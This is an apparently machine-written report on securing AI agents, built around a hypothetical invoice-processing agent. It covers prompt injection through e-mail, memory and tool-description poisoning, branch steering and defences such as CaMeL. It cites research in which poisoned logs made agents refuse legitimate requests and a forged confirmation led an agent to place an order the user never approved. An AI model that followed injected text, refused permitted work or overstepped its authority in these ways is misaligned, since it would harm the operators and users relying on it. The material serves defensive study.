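# Autonomy and Control in AI Agent Architectures: Assessing Planning, Reflection, Memory, Tools and Sandboxes

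## The parts of an AI agent and what it means to control it

An AI agent is a language model placed in software that lets it act. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. Inside an agent, that output can be a request to search a file, run a program or send a message. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model chooses the next step. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as "models using tools in loops". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, does not count a system without a loop as an agent, because the loop lets a system change course after seeing the result of its last step.

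Organisations already use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. Controlling an agent is difficult because it acts on text that strangers can write and because its parts usually come from several suppliers.

### One invoice, part by part

A hypothetical company uses an agent to handle 2,000 supplier invoices a month. The company rents the agent's model from a provider, which runs the model on its own servers. The software around the model is open source, and the company buys a memory service from a third firm. One day, a packaging supplier emails an invoice for 12 pallets at €380 each, a total of €4,560.

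The harness acts first. This is the software around the model that runs the loop, passes on requests and assembles what the model sees. It puts the company's standing instructions, the new e-mail and a list of available tools into one text and sends that to the model. The model replies with a request to look up the supplier's contract. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This cycle of choosing a step, acting, reading the result and choosing again is the planning loop. (Reid and colleagues use a separate word, "scaffold", for the extra code that provides tools and memory. Lin and colleagues make do with "harness", which is simpler.)

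The contracts are in a knowledge store, a collection of documents that the agent searches but does not normally write to. The agreed price is €380 a pallet. The model then retrieves any notes on this supplier from persistent memory, which the agent itself wrote in earlier sessions. The notes contain a bank account number and a remark that the supplier often sends corrected invoices within a week. The price and account number both match, so the model drafts a payment of €4,560.

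The harness now sends the draft back to the model with an instruction to check it. This step is called reflection: an agent assesses its own output and revises its plan. The model finds that no step has compared the pallets billed with the pallets delivered. It writes a reconciliation script, which the harness runs in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the code can reach. The script finds 11 pallets in the warehouse records. The model cuts the draft to €4,180, emails the supplier about the twelfth pallet and adds a line to memory. A clerk in accounts then releases the payment.

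The mail reader, contract search, script runner and payment form are all tools, meaning functions that the harness can run at the model's request. In this case the model chained them, filling in the payment form with the price from the search and the quantity from the script.

Words such as "plan" and "check" describe the text that the model produces, and Reid and colleagues caution that they do not imply human-like understanding. They also observe that agents do best on tasks such as programming, where software can verify a result immediately. For the invoice, a script can verify whether 11 times 380 is 4,180, but no script in the sandbox can verify whether a new bank account belongs to the supplier.

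### How outside text becomes an instruction

In the pallet case, all of the model's input reached it as one stretch of text. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a security guide, describes the same design, in which the agent's software combines its standing instructions, the user's request, its memory and outside material into a single prompt. Developers often set the instructions apart with special markers, but the model has to interpret the markers too, so they don't enforce the separation. Language models lack the separate channel that a well-written database program uses to pass in data, such as a customer's name, so that the database never reads it as a command.

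Prompt injection exploits this with text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. An attacker needs only the accounts department's e-mail address to send such text to the invoice agent, and may send it from a supplier's hacked mailbox without the supplier knowing.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of research from 2023 to 2025, finds that cleaning the input and marking off outside text both help, but neither is reliable yet. It concludes that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is a design rule, not a measured failure rate, and newer models may well resist more attempts than the models studied. The rule still seems right for the invoice company, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

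In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Dehghantanha's survey treats two as critical. Outside content crosses the first when it enters the model's input, and the model's output crosses the second when it goes to the tools. At the second boundary, the survey advises treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and says the surrounding software must validate its every request. In the invoice agent, the first boundary is between the mailbox and the model, and the second is between the model and the payment form. Memory complicates this, because the agent can save a sentence from Tuesday's e-mail and retrieve it on Friday, when it may look like one of the company's own notes.

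A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can influence it or extract something from it. Here it obviously includes the mailbox, but it also includes the memory vendor and the open-source code in the harness, even though no supplier ever writes to either directly.

Injection would matter much less if agents only produced text. When a chatbot wrongly calls an invoice correct, the person who asked may catch the error, but an agent with a payment tool can act on it by ordering a bank payment. Google calls such cases "rogue actions" and includes accidents that involve no attacker, such as an agent sharing private data by e-mailing the wrong "Mike". Tools can also leak company information. Google's list of routes includes e-mails, shared documents and web addresses containing the data, so a tool that appears only to read web pages could disclose contract prices.

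### Capability, authority, autonomy and control

How dangerous an agent is depends on several properties that are easy to confuse. Capability is what the agent is technically able to do. If the payment tool logs in to the bank with the finance director's credentials, and those credentials allow transfers of any sum to any account, then the agent is capable of making any such transfer, whatever the company intended.

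Authority is what the company permits, such as payments to listed suppliers up to €5,000. The company can write this limit into the standing instructions, but the model receives those as text, and an injected sentence may override them. A check inside the payment tool rejects any larger sum no matter what the model requests, which reduces the agent's capability to match its authority. Google also recommends this, calling it least privilege, the principle that a program should have no more permissions than its task requires.

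Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person deciding or approving. Reid and colleagues connect it with approval checkpoints in the harness, whereas Google connects it with the complexity of the agent's plans, from picking a ready-made workflow to composing many new steps. These two senses can differ. In the pallet invoice example, the model composed its own steps, but a clerk still released the money. The approval sense is more useful for an operator worried about losses, but it has to be applied to each action separately, because the e-mail to the supplier and the new line in memory both went through without anyone checking them.

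An agent can have high autonomy and narrow authority. For example, an agent might sort incoming invoices into folders all night, unsupervised, with permission only to read and label them. Another agent might have broad authority but little autonomy, able to change any supplier's bank details and pay any amount, but only after a person has approved each step. Google writes that autonomy "directly governs the potential severity" of a security failure when the agent's actions lack guardrails. That condition matters because the first agent's narrow permissions limit the damage to misfiled invoices, however freely it runs. With the second agent, preventing damage depends on how carefully the person checks each step before approving it.

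Control is the operator's ability to see what the agent does and to limit, change or stop it. If the agent starts paying duplicate invoices on a Friday evening, the company has control to the extent that someone can discover this from the logs, halt the loop and recall the orders already waiting at the bank. Low autonomy does not guarantee control. If the clerk who approves payments sees only a summary that the agent wrote, the company still doesn't have much control.

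### Who holds the means of control

Whether an operator controls an agent depends on whether the operator can limit the agent's behaviour at all, and on whether the operator or a supplier holds the means of doing so.

The invoice company has more control over some parts than others. Its €5,000 limit sits in the payment tool, in code that the company runs and can edit, so the answer to both questions is yes. If a note in memory is poisoned, the company can ask the vendor's service to delete it, and the service presumably does, but only the vendor can see whether a copy survives. The company can choose what text to send to the model and which of the model's requests to honour. It cannot examine the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its output) or stop the provider from replacing or retiring the model. Dehghantanha's survey lists the weights among the components whose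 compromise undermines the whole system, together with the standing instructions, the sandbox, the stored credentials and the company's own document index. By that list, the company depends on its provider for one of the parts it most needs to trust.

A firm can own every part of an agent without limiting what the agent can do. A rival firm might run an openly available model on its own machines, with its own harness and memory database, and then give the agent the finance director's bank login. That firm would depend on no supplier to run its agent, but it would have set no limit on what the agent could pay.

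A stack (the full set of parts, from model to sandbox) is "self-controllable" if it passes on both counts, meaning that its operator can itself inspect, limit, change, stop and replace every essential part. The folder agent fails on the second count if it runs entirely on a supplier's servers, and the rival firm fails on the first.

Marketing and policy documents tend to address either who holds the data or what keeps an agent within bounds, while giving the impression of having covered both. CAICT's *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告* (2026), a Chinese study of company agents written with the security vendor 360, recommends private deployment to banks and hospitals because it gives them complete autonomy and control over their data. To keep agents within bounds, the study separately recommends narrow permissions, sandbox isolation, automatic cut-offs and human takeover for high-risk operations. A company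 could deploy an agent privately and still neglect these safeguards.

Lin and colleagues set a strict standard for what counts as "every essential part" of a model. They call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if outsiders can rebuild its weights from public data by public steps, with no proprietary ingredient anywhere upstream. A model with downloadable weights but secret training data fails. They do accept certain widely used datasets without tracing them to their original writers, and they expect early systems to be hybrids, perhaps with a proprietary model in charge. Full openness is more than the invoice company needs for its task. Downloadable weights would let it run the model itself, freeze a version and alter it, which is most of what "change, stop and replace" requires. The company could still inspect the model only partially, because it would not know what went into the training.

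### 自主可控 and its translations

"Self-controllable" is a literal translation of a Chinese policy phrase, 自主可控 (*zìzhǔ kěkòng*). The second half simply means "controllable", but the first half can mean "independent", "indigenous" or "autonomous".

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should build a 自主可控 foundation of hardware and software for AI. English translations of the term vary. China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), from the state press, has "independent, controllable". A Georgetown University translation, CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has "autonomously controllable". Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* comes closest to the literal form with "self-controlled", and explains the demand as one for independence from foreign suppliers and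 platforms. An editor's note in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford translation project, prefers "independent or indigenous" and considers it clear that the term means free of problematic foreign dependencies or interference. Chinese scholars also differ. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "independent and controllable" in *Independent and Controllable Industrial Internet for Intelligent Manufacturing*, while Wang and Fu (2026) use "autonomy and controllability" in *Measuring the level of autonomy and controllability of manufacturing industries*. None of these sources uses the phrase to describe a machine that controls itself, although an English reader might guess that meaning.

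It reflects a concern about supply. In *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*, a 2018 speech, Xi (2021) called for "independent control of key and core technologies" and warned that China may be unable to buy such technologies when it needs them. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) connects that year's speeches with American sanctions and traces the theme of self-reliance back to China's isolation after its break with the Soviet Union. Translating the term as "independent" stresses the end of reliance on foreigners, while "indigenous" suggests the milder and more common ambition of making more valuable things at home.

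The 2025 readout uses different words for the behaviour of AI itself. In CSET's translation, Xi asks for the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI, along with technology monitoring and early warning of risks. So the Chinese text already separates the two questions about control, and 自主可控 mainly concerns who holds the means.

CIIPA's *Autonomous and controllable cybersecurity technology* (2025), a software-testing standard from a Chinese industry alliance, formally defines the phrase. A product qualifies if its core technology, parts and production do not depend on outside countries or companies, and if it also meets security and regulatory requirements. The scoring is narrower than the definition. It is based on the share of components that are either written by the developer or open source of Chinese origin. A program with 60 components written in-house, 25 Chinese open-source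 components and 15 foreign ones has a rate of 85 per cent and gets four points out of five for technical mastery. Replacing the foreign components with Chinese ones would earn the fifth point, even if the developer understood none of the new code. The score therefore reflects national origin, which is a poor guide to whether a particular company can read and repair its own harness.

CIIPA also defines a related term, 安全可控, taken from a 2018 national standard. It describes a product that does not undermine users' power over their data, their control of the product or their freedom to choose another. This is much closer to what an operator needs than the better-known phrase, and "self-controllable", as used for agent stacks, draws on it at least as much.

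Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents in May. The guidelines define agents as systems with autonomous perception, memory, decision-making and execution. The Chinese text, in Sinocism's edited bilingual version, uses 自主 for "autonomous". This adds a further confusion, because the same word describes an agent's independence from people and, in 自主可控, a country's independence from suppliers. Making an agent more independent of people can easily reduce its operator's control, yet the guidelines' governing principle is 安全可控, safety and controllability.

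European policy uses "sovereignty" for a similar idea. Under operational sovereignty, the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework covers whether organisations in the EU can in practice run, maintain and further develop a technology "independently of foreign control". The second question is roughly the same, but concerns the operator's independence from a supplier's control. "Operational autonomy" has a less settled meaning. Tech Jack Solutions, a trade site, uses it for what providers would have to show in the upper tiers of the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, and lists its definition as still under negotiation. The proposal dates from June 2026 and, as IAPP's *The EU's proposed CADA* notes, still has to pass the Parliament and the Council. Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* criticises the failure to define that term.

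The Chinese and European terms are of limited use to anyone running an agent because the "self" they refer to is mostly a country or a union. If the invoice company were in Lille and its memory vendor in Lyon, on French servers under French law, the arrangement could do well on any test of foreign control, but the company would still have to take the vendor's word that the poisoned note was gone.

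## How to map an agent's components and entry points

An assessment starts with a map of the agent, because the invoice company cannot work out who controls each part until it knows what all the parts are. To make the map, the company lists the components, draws how data moves between them, marks the trust boundaries and records who can write to each input.

Recording who wrote each text takes the most care, because the writer is often not the party that delivers it. The company's search tool, for example, delivers contracts to the model that a supplier's lawyers may have drafted. If the map shows only the search tool, those contracts look like internal data.

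*Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) organises 247 papers around information flow, delegated authority and persistent state. These translate into three questions about any component: what text reaches it, what it can do in the company's name, and what it keeps. The memory service keeps text for months and cannot pay anyone, but the model reads that text before filling in the payment form, which keeps little but can start a payment. Stored text can therefore influence a payment, so the connections on the map matter as much as the components.

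The list should also include parts that do no visible work on an invoice, such as the log store and the repositories from which an agent might fetch new tools or other agents. The architecture diagram in *The Road to Agentic AI*, an article from the security vendor TrendAI, has boxes for these. It also gives external parts their own colour, which the invoice company should copy because so much of its agent comes from outside.

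### Seven layers and four time classes

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) presents a more detailed scheme, the Layered Attack Surface Model, which divides an agent into seven layers. Each layer has its own assumption that an attacker can exploit. Two parts belong to different layers if an attack on one is invisible at the other without extra monitoring and the controls that work on one do not apply to the other.

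The model also classifies attacks by the delay between planting and harm. In class T1 the harm comes in the same call to the language model, and in T2 it comes later in the same session. In T3 the agent writes the attacker's text to persistent memory, and a later session acts on it. T4 covers delays not defined by sessions, such as a trigger hidden in the language model's weights during training, or behaviour that drifts over hundreds of sessions without anyone having planted anything.

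Seven layers and four classes make a grid of 28 cells. Chu screened 1,634 search records down to 116 papers published between January 2021 and April 2026. Each paper was placed in one or more cells, for a total of 144 assignments. The last four columns below show the number of assignments in each cell.

| Layer | Assumption an attacker exploits | In the invoice agent | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
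| 1. Foundation | The trained weights are sound | The rented model | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 2. Cognitive | The model's own reasoning is correct | The plan for checking an invoice | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Memory | Retrieved text is reliable | Supplier notes, contract store | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 4. Tool execution | Tool results are true | Mail reader, script runner, payment form | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5. Coordination | Other agents' messages deserve the trust their role carries | None that the company knows of | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
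| 6. Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models are harmless | Open-source harness code, bought-in tools | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Governance | Logs reflect what the agent intended | Run logs | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

One of Chu's four findings from the grid is that layers 5 to 7 in classes T3 and T4 hold only nine of the 144 assignments, or 6.3 per cent, although they contain the most severe threats. The count is right, but layers 5 to 7 have only 38 assignments in all and the two slow classes, T3 and T4, have 39, so about ten would fall in both if layer and delay were unrelated. Researchers have therefore not neglected this combination any more than they have neglected those layers and classes overall. The claim about severity is weaker still, because Chu gives no severity scores and one of the three examples, corruption of long-term memory, belongs to layer 3.

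Chu also attributes every attack in layer 4 to the same cause, which is that tool results enter the model's input without a label showing how far to trust them, even though the outside world is an agent's least trusted source. This explanation fits a supplier's e-mail with an injected instruction. It fits poorly when an agent accumulates excessive access through a chain of individually permitted calls, or when somebody uses an agent to break into other people's software. Elsewhere in the survey, Chu writes "nearly all", which is easier to defend.

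Chu also finds no published defence for seven of the 28 cells, and documented attacks in three of those seven. The survey's table lists papers in six of the seven, including nine on layer 1 in class T2, so the count of three may be too low. The cells that do have defences may be less well protected than they appear, because Chu recorded what each defence is supposed to cover without measuring whether it works. Chu also finds that none of ten security benchmarks tests T3 or T4 attacks.

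All of these numbers depend on the judgement of Chu, who coded every paper alone and says the cell counts are accurate to plus or minus one at best. Even that seems optimistic, because recoding the eight most doubtful papers moved one cell by two. When Chu dropped papers and shifted assignments at random, the thin corner's share stayed below 9 per cent, but Chu acknowledges that such tests cannot reveal a consistent bias in how one reader sorts papers. The search also left out most vendor advisories and hacker-conference talks, where practitioners often report attacks first. Chu also included 26 recent papers because they addressed thinly covered areas, which if anything makes the gaps look smaller than they are. The grid is a good checklist of places to look, though it is a poor guide to how dangerous each one is.

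### Can one control catch an attack on another part?

Chu's boldest claim is a theorem: a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack at another. Let X₁ to X₇ stand for the data at each layer. Suppose a control at layer *i* raises its alarm on the basis of Xᵢ alone. Suppose also that an attack at layer *j* changes only Xⱼ and leaves the data at every other layer distributed as before. Then

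P(alarm | attack) = P(alarm | no attack).

If a control receives the same input whether or not an attack has occurred, it raises the alarm equally often in both cases. For instance, a filter that reads only incoming e-mail cannot detect tampering with the model's weights.

This is true, but it follows almost immediately from the assumptions, and real attacks often break them. Suppose an e-mail persuades the invoice agent that a supplier has a new bank account. The text arrives through the mail reader in layer 4, alters the plan in layer 2 and ends up in memory in layer 3. A week later the model copies the account number into the payment form. If the payment tool compares the number with an approved list, it will reject the payment whichever route the number took. An attack that changed only the memory could never move money. Chu states that the theorem excludes attacks that spread across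 layers, yet the survey also observes that dangerous attacks often spread this way.

A control can stop an attack without detecting it. A sandbox with no network access prevents a script from sending contract prices to a stranger, whether the script resulted from an e-mail, a poisoned note or a faulty model. Chu's claim covers controls that detect or block attacks in the main text, but the formal version covers only alarms.

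Published tests support this. *Progent* (2025) describes rules that limit which tool calls an agent may make and with what arguments. On AgentDojo, a collection of injection tests for agents that use tools, the rules cut the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's aim from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. This is only a partial test of the theorem, because those attacks also enter through tools, the same layer as the defence. But it shows that a control can block the effect of malicious text without detecting the text itself.

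Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, comes closer to a direct test. Han recorded the traffic between agent software and model, which shows which of them stopped an attack. The model may refuse, begin and then stop, or comply fully but have its action blocked by the surrounding software. An ordinary attack success rate counts all of these as failed attacks, so a defender can't use it to decide what to strengthen. Across 1,000 cases, with three agent programs and five models, Han found that models recognised malicious content markedly better when the agent software had already labelled it as untrusted. A control at the entry point therefore improved detection inside the model, an effect that an assessor would miss by scoring each layer separately. However, Han tuned the attacks to produce all four outcomes, so the study doesn't show how common each one is in practice.

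A more modest version of Chu's claim is easier to defend. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) presents a scanner that splits an agent into four layers and uses a different detection method for each, from matching known signatures in the infrastructure to judging how the model behaves under attack. Signature matching cannot find unsafe behaviour in a model, and using a model's judgement to find a known software flaw would be needlessly unreliable. The invoice company therefore needs more than one detector, but one well-placed limit can cover many entry points. The account check at the payment form protects payments against bad e-mails, notes and contracts, but it would not stop the agent from e-mailing the company's contract prices to a competitor.

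### Routes and levels of access

Chu's grid locates attacks but doesn't show how an attacker gets from one location to another. The reference pipeline in Dehghantanha's survey shows this better by following a request from the user through an optional planner to the model, then to a tool and back into memory, with a search component supplying documents along the way. The survey numbers ten attack surfaces on this loop and matches them with five kinds of attacker: an outsider who can only send prompts, someone who controls content the agent may read, a supplier of compromised components, an insider, and someone who has taken over an outside service the agent relies on.

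For each type of entry point, the survey records what the attacker needs beforehand and where the effect persists. To poison a document index, for example, an attacker must be able to change the collection, and the effect then stays in the index. The survey also describes five common attack routes. In one, an attacker uses one tool to set up the misuse of another. Each step looks harmless by itself, so a clerk checking the invoice agent's log line by line could miss the attack.

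Dehghantanha proposes measuring routes by "privilege-escalation distance", the smallest number of steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action. In the invoice agent, a supplier's text passes in four steps from the mailbox to the model, the payment form, the clerk and the bank. But the text can reach an outgoing e-mail in only two steps, from the mailbox to the model and then to the mail tool. If the company counts sending e-mail as privileged, the distance for the whole agent is two. The measure helps find such shortcuts, but it is a crude score because every step counts the same by default. Putting a program that summarises e-mails in front of the model would add as much distance as the clerk does, even if the summaries repeated the attacker's instructions.

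Neither survey measures how much an attacker gains from deeper access. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Risky-Bench*, do, using simulated agents for food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. They distinguish three levels of access:

- Interface-level access lets an attacker write user requests or plant text in the agent's surroundings, such as a product description.
- State-level access lets an attacker alter the agent's memory or the results its tools return.
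- Control-level access lets an attacker rewrite the standing instructions.

These levels contain five attack surfaces. The benchmark has 750 tasks, 50 for each surface in each of the three services. Seven agents broke the safety rule under test in 25 to 60 per cent of the tasks on average, according to an AI judge whose verdicts two people checked. In one case, a forged confirmation from an ordering tool led an agent to place an order the user had not confirmed.

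Zheng and colleagues then added the safety rules to the delivery agents' standing instructions. The success rate of attacks through user requests fell from 20.3 to 4.6 per cent, and that of attacks through the surroundings fell from 11.1 to 4.4 per cent. But attacks through tool results succeeded 45.3 per cent of the time, and those through altered instructions 43.4 per cent. The models tested, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind today's best, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The contrast between surfaces is more informative, as the rules helped much less when the malicious text looked like part of the system.

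These percentages assume that the attacker already has the access in question, and the levels can make some access look harder to get than it is. An attacker may be able to change memory without breaking in, even though memory counts as state-level. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an agent may save corrupted tool inputs during its regular work, as when the invoice agent saves a sentence from a supplier's e-mail.

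### The invoice agent's map

The table below lists indirect writers as well as direct ones, for that reason.

| Component | Who can write to it | What it can influence | How long an effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone who has the address | The model's next step and, through it, every tool | One session, unless the agent saves the text |
| Contract store | Purchasing staff; suppliers, through the drafts they send | The prices the agent accepts | Until someone corrects the document and its index entry |
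| Warehouse records | Warehouse staff | The quantity the agent pays for | Until someone corrects the record |
| Persistent memory | The agent; the vendor; suppliers, through e-mails the agent saves | Account numbers and remarks the agent relies on later | Until the vendor deletes the note and any copies |
| Session summary | The agent, from everything it has read | What the model knows late in a long session | One session, or longer if the agent saves it |
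| Standing instructions | The company's developers | Every decision | Until the next edit |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains each tool, including outside firms | Which tool the model picks and how it fills in the request | Every session until someone corrects or removes them |
| Model | The provider | Every decision | Until the provider or the company changes the version |
| Harness code | The company's developers; open-source contributors, through updates | What the model sees and which requests go through | Until the company installs a clean version |
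| Script runner | The model, which writes the scripts | Reconciliation results and any files within reach | Until the company resets the workspace |
| Payment form | The model; the clerk | The company's money | Permanently, unless the bank can recall the payment |
| Logs | The harness, which may copy in text from e-mails | Investigations, and the agent itself if it reads them | As long as the company keeps them |

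Outsiders can affect the mailbox, the contract store and the memory without logging in, so those rows deserve attention first. The map also shows where one correction is not enough. If a false account number arrives by e-mail, deleting the e-mail leaves the note in memory and possibly a copy in the logs.

The last column differs from Chu's time classes, which measure how long an attack takes to cause harm. Chu puts a compromised tool supplier in T2, meaning harm within a single session, but also describes a real case in which an e-mail tool leaked messages over an extended period. The harm began quickly each time and kept recurring. How long the harm continues matters more to an operator deciding what to clean up than how quickly it starts.

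### Parts that maps often leave out

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. The model uses them to learn what each tool does, and the harness typically loads them before the user types anything. *MCPTox* (2025) tested 20 agents with malicious instructions hidden in these descriptions. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the instruction with a different, legitimate tool. A poisoned description for a currency converter could therefore make the invoice agent misdirect a payment through its payment form without ever running the converter, so checking the converter's activity would not reveal the attack.

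Session summaries cause a similar problem. When a session grows too long for the model's input, the harness may have the model summarize it. The summary can keep a claim from a supplier's e-mail but omit the supplier's name, so the claim reads like something the agent established itself. Chu describes attacks on this process that turn a false premise into a lasting belief in memory. The map should show the summary as a separate component and list everyone whose text goes into it as a possible writer.

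Logs become an input once an agent learns from records of its past runs. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that derive their own security rules from such records. One recorded run in which the agent obeyed an injected instruction was enough to produce a rule so broad that the agent began refusing legitimate requests. Success on legitimate tasks recovered to roughly 60 to 65 per cent with further normal use, but the bad rule stayed in memory. The attack failed against agents that resisted the original injection. If the invoice agent learned from its logs, one hostile e-mail might leave it rejecting genuine invoices for weeks.

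Agents that staff install without approval are the hardest to map because no architecture diagram includes them. Someone in accounts might connect a personal assistant to the shared mailbox to draft replies to suppliers. The assistant would read the same hostile e-mails as the invoice agent, and its replies would look trustworthy because they came from a colleague's address. The company would have two agents exchanging messages, and the "None that the company knows of" entry for layer 5 would be wrong. To find such assistants, the company can check which applications have access to its mailbox, files and bank. That check can miss a browser extension that works through an employee's own login, so the company also has to ask its staff what they use.

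## Planning loops and who decides the next step

A supplier's e-mail can influence the invoice agent's use of every tool because the model reads the e-mail before choosing its next step. An agent that chose all its steps before reading any e-mail would avoid this, but it might never notice a missing pallet. Most disagreement about planning loops concerns this trade-off between limiting outside influence and responding to new information.

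### When the agent chooses its steps

In a fixed workflow, developers write the order of steps in ordinary code. The code runs the same steps for every invoice: read the e-mail, extract the figures, look up the contract, check the warehouse records, and fill in the payment form. The model works only inside single steps, such as extracting figures from a scanned PDF. An injected sentence can make the model extract the wrong figure but cannot add a step. It can change the route only where the code branches on the model's answer. If credit notes and invoices follow different paths, an attacker can word an e-mail so that the model's answer sends it down the wrong one.

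In a plan-first agent, the model chooses the steps after reading only text that the company trusts. For example, a clerk asks the agent to process today's e-mailed invoice from the packaging supplier. The model lists the tool calls it will need, and the harness then carries them out. The list is complete before any model reads the e-mail, so an instruction in the e-mail cannot add a tool call. This protection fails if outside text gets into the request itself, such as when the clerk pastes in a paragraph from the supplier.

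The agent that handled the pallet invoice used a replanning loop. This design goes back to ReAct, a 2022 method by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and reads the result of each action before continuing. The loop let the invoice agent discover that nobody had counted the pallets. It also lets an e-mail opened at the first step affect the ninth step, because the e-mail's text stays in the model's input.

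A plan-first agent has to keep commands separate from outside text only once, while it writes the plan, whereas a replanning agent has to do so at every step.

### Six patterns and what they give up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this rule with current language models, so their six patterns narrow what the agent can do.

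| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results | Any task that requires the model to read an invoice |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the values that go into those calls | Steps that depend on earlier results |
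| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no; a later step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document | Tasks that don't divide up by document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and calls tools; a quarantined model without tools reads outside text and returns variables that the first model cannot open | Falsify what is in a variable | A planner that can react to what the text says |
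| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Falsify values and sway the program's branches | Responses that the program did not anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Act through the retrieved data, if that is hostile too | Replies that take account of the user's wording |

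Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds the month's invoices among a set of files and e-mails the information to the accounts department. A separate model call is used to check whether each file is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file is wrongly counted as an invoice, which its sender could have achieved anyway by writing a fake one.

Plan-then-execute offers limited protection because commands that look harmless can do damage in combination. Even if a plan contains only a file search and a command to move files, hostile text may induce the agent to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. Assessors therefore have to consider what the planned commands could do with the worst possible inputs.

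How much an agent loses by planning first also depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an e-mail and calendar assistant would lose little, since untrusted text should rarely determine which actions it takes. The same applies to most of the company's 2,000 monthly invoices. An agent debugging software would lose more, because its next command usually depends on the last error message.

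### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and adds labels to the data. Its main idea is to separate control flow, which is the choice and order of tool calls, from data flow, which is the movement of values between them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process, which would run as follows for an invoice:

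1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the supplier's e-mail.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from the e-mail, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. That model has no tools and returns a value in a set format, such as an amount or an account number.
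4. The interpreter stores the value with labels, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. It also tracks which later values depend on it.
5. Before each tool call, a short function called a policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

An injected instruction can fool the quarantined model, but this can change only the content of a variable. The separation also means that the privileged model writes code to handle results it has not seen, so it needs to know the format of every tool's output in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add these formats to the tool descriptions before CaMeL completed a reasonable share of tasks in their tests.

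### The account number on the invoice

Suppose an attacker takes over the packaging supplier's mailbox and sends a genuine-looking invoice for 11 pallets with the attacker's bank account number on it. The e-mail contains no hidden instruction. The agent reads it, extracts the figures, checks the contract and the warehouse, and fills in the payment form, all in the planned order. A fixed plan protects that order but not the account number, which is the only value the attack depends on, so €4,180 goes to the attacker unless the clerk notices.

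CaMeL's labels can stop this payment. The account number has a label showing that it came from an e-mail, and a policy can refuse any payment to such an account. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule of this kind in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means "at every point on every possible path", so the rule requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. The invoice agent could satisfy it by taking the account number from a supplier list that accounts staff maintain, and calculating the amount by multiplying the contract price by the warehouse count. It would then use the invoice only as a prompt to pay and a check on its own result. This works only if the contract store is rightly labelled trusted, which is debatable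 when suppliers draft some of the contracts.

Policies are hard to write well. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) criticises CaMeL's rule for bank transfers in the AgentDojo injection tests. The rule requires the recipient to come from the user's request, which blocks legitimate payments to recipients named elsewhere. It doesn't restrict the amount, so hostile text could still raise it. For the invoice company, a strict rule would also block payments to a supplier that really had changed banks. That seems acceptable, because a phone call to the supplier can confirm the new account.

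Branches in the plan create another weakness. If the program contains the line "if the supplier has confirmed the new account, use it", an attacker only needs to make the quarantined model return "yes". The payment then follows a branch that the planner wrote. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering. They demonstrated it by using a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement to lead an agent to another website.

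### What CaMeL achieves on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report a completion rate of 67 per cent for an early version of CaMeL. Reruns in 2026 also showed CaMeL stopping nearly all attacks, but at a higher cost.

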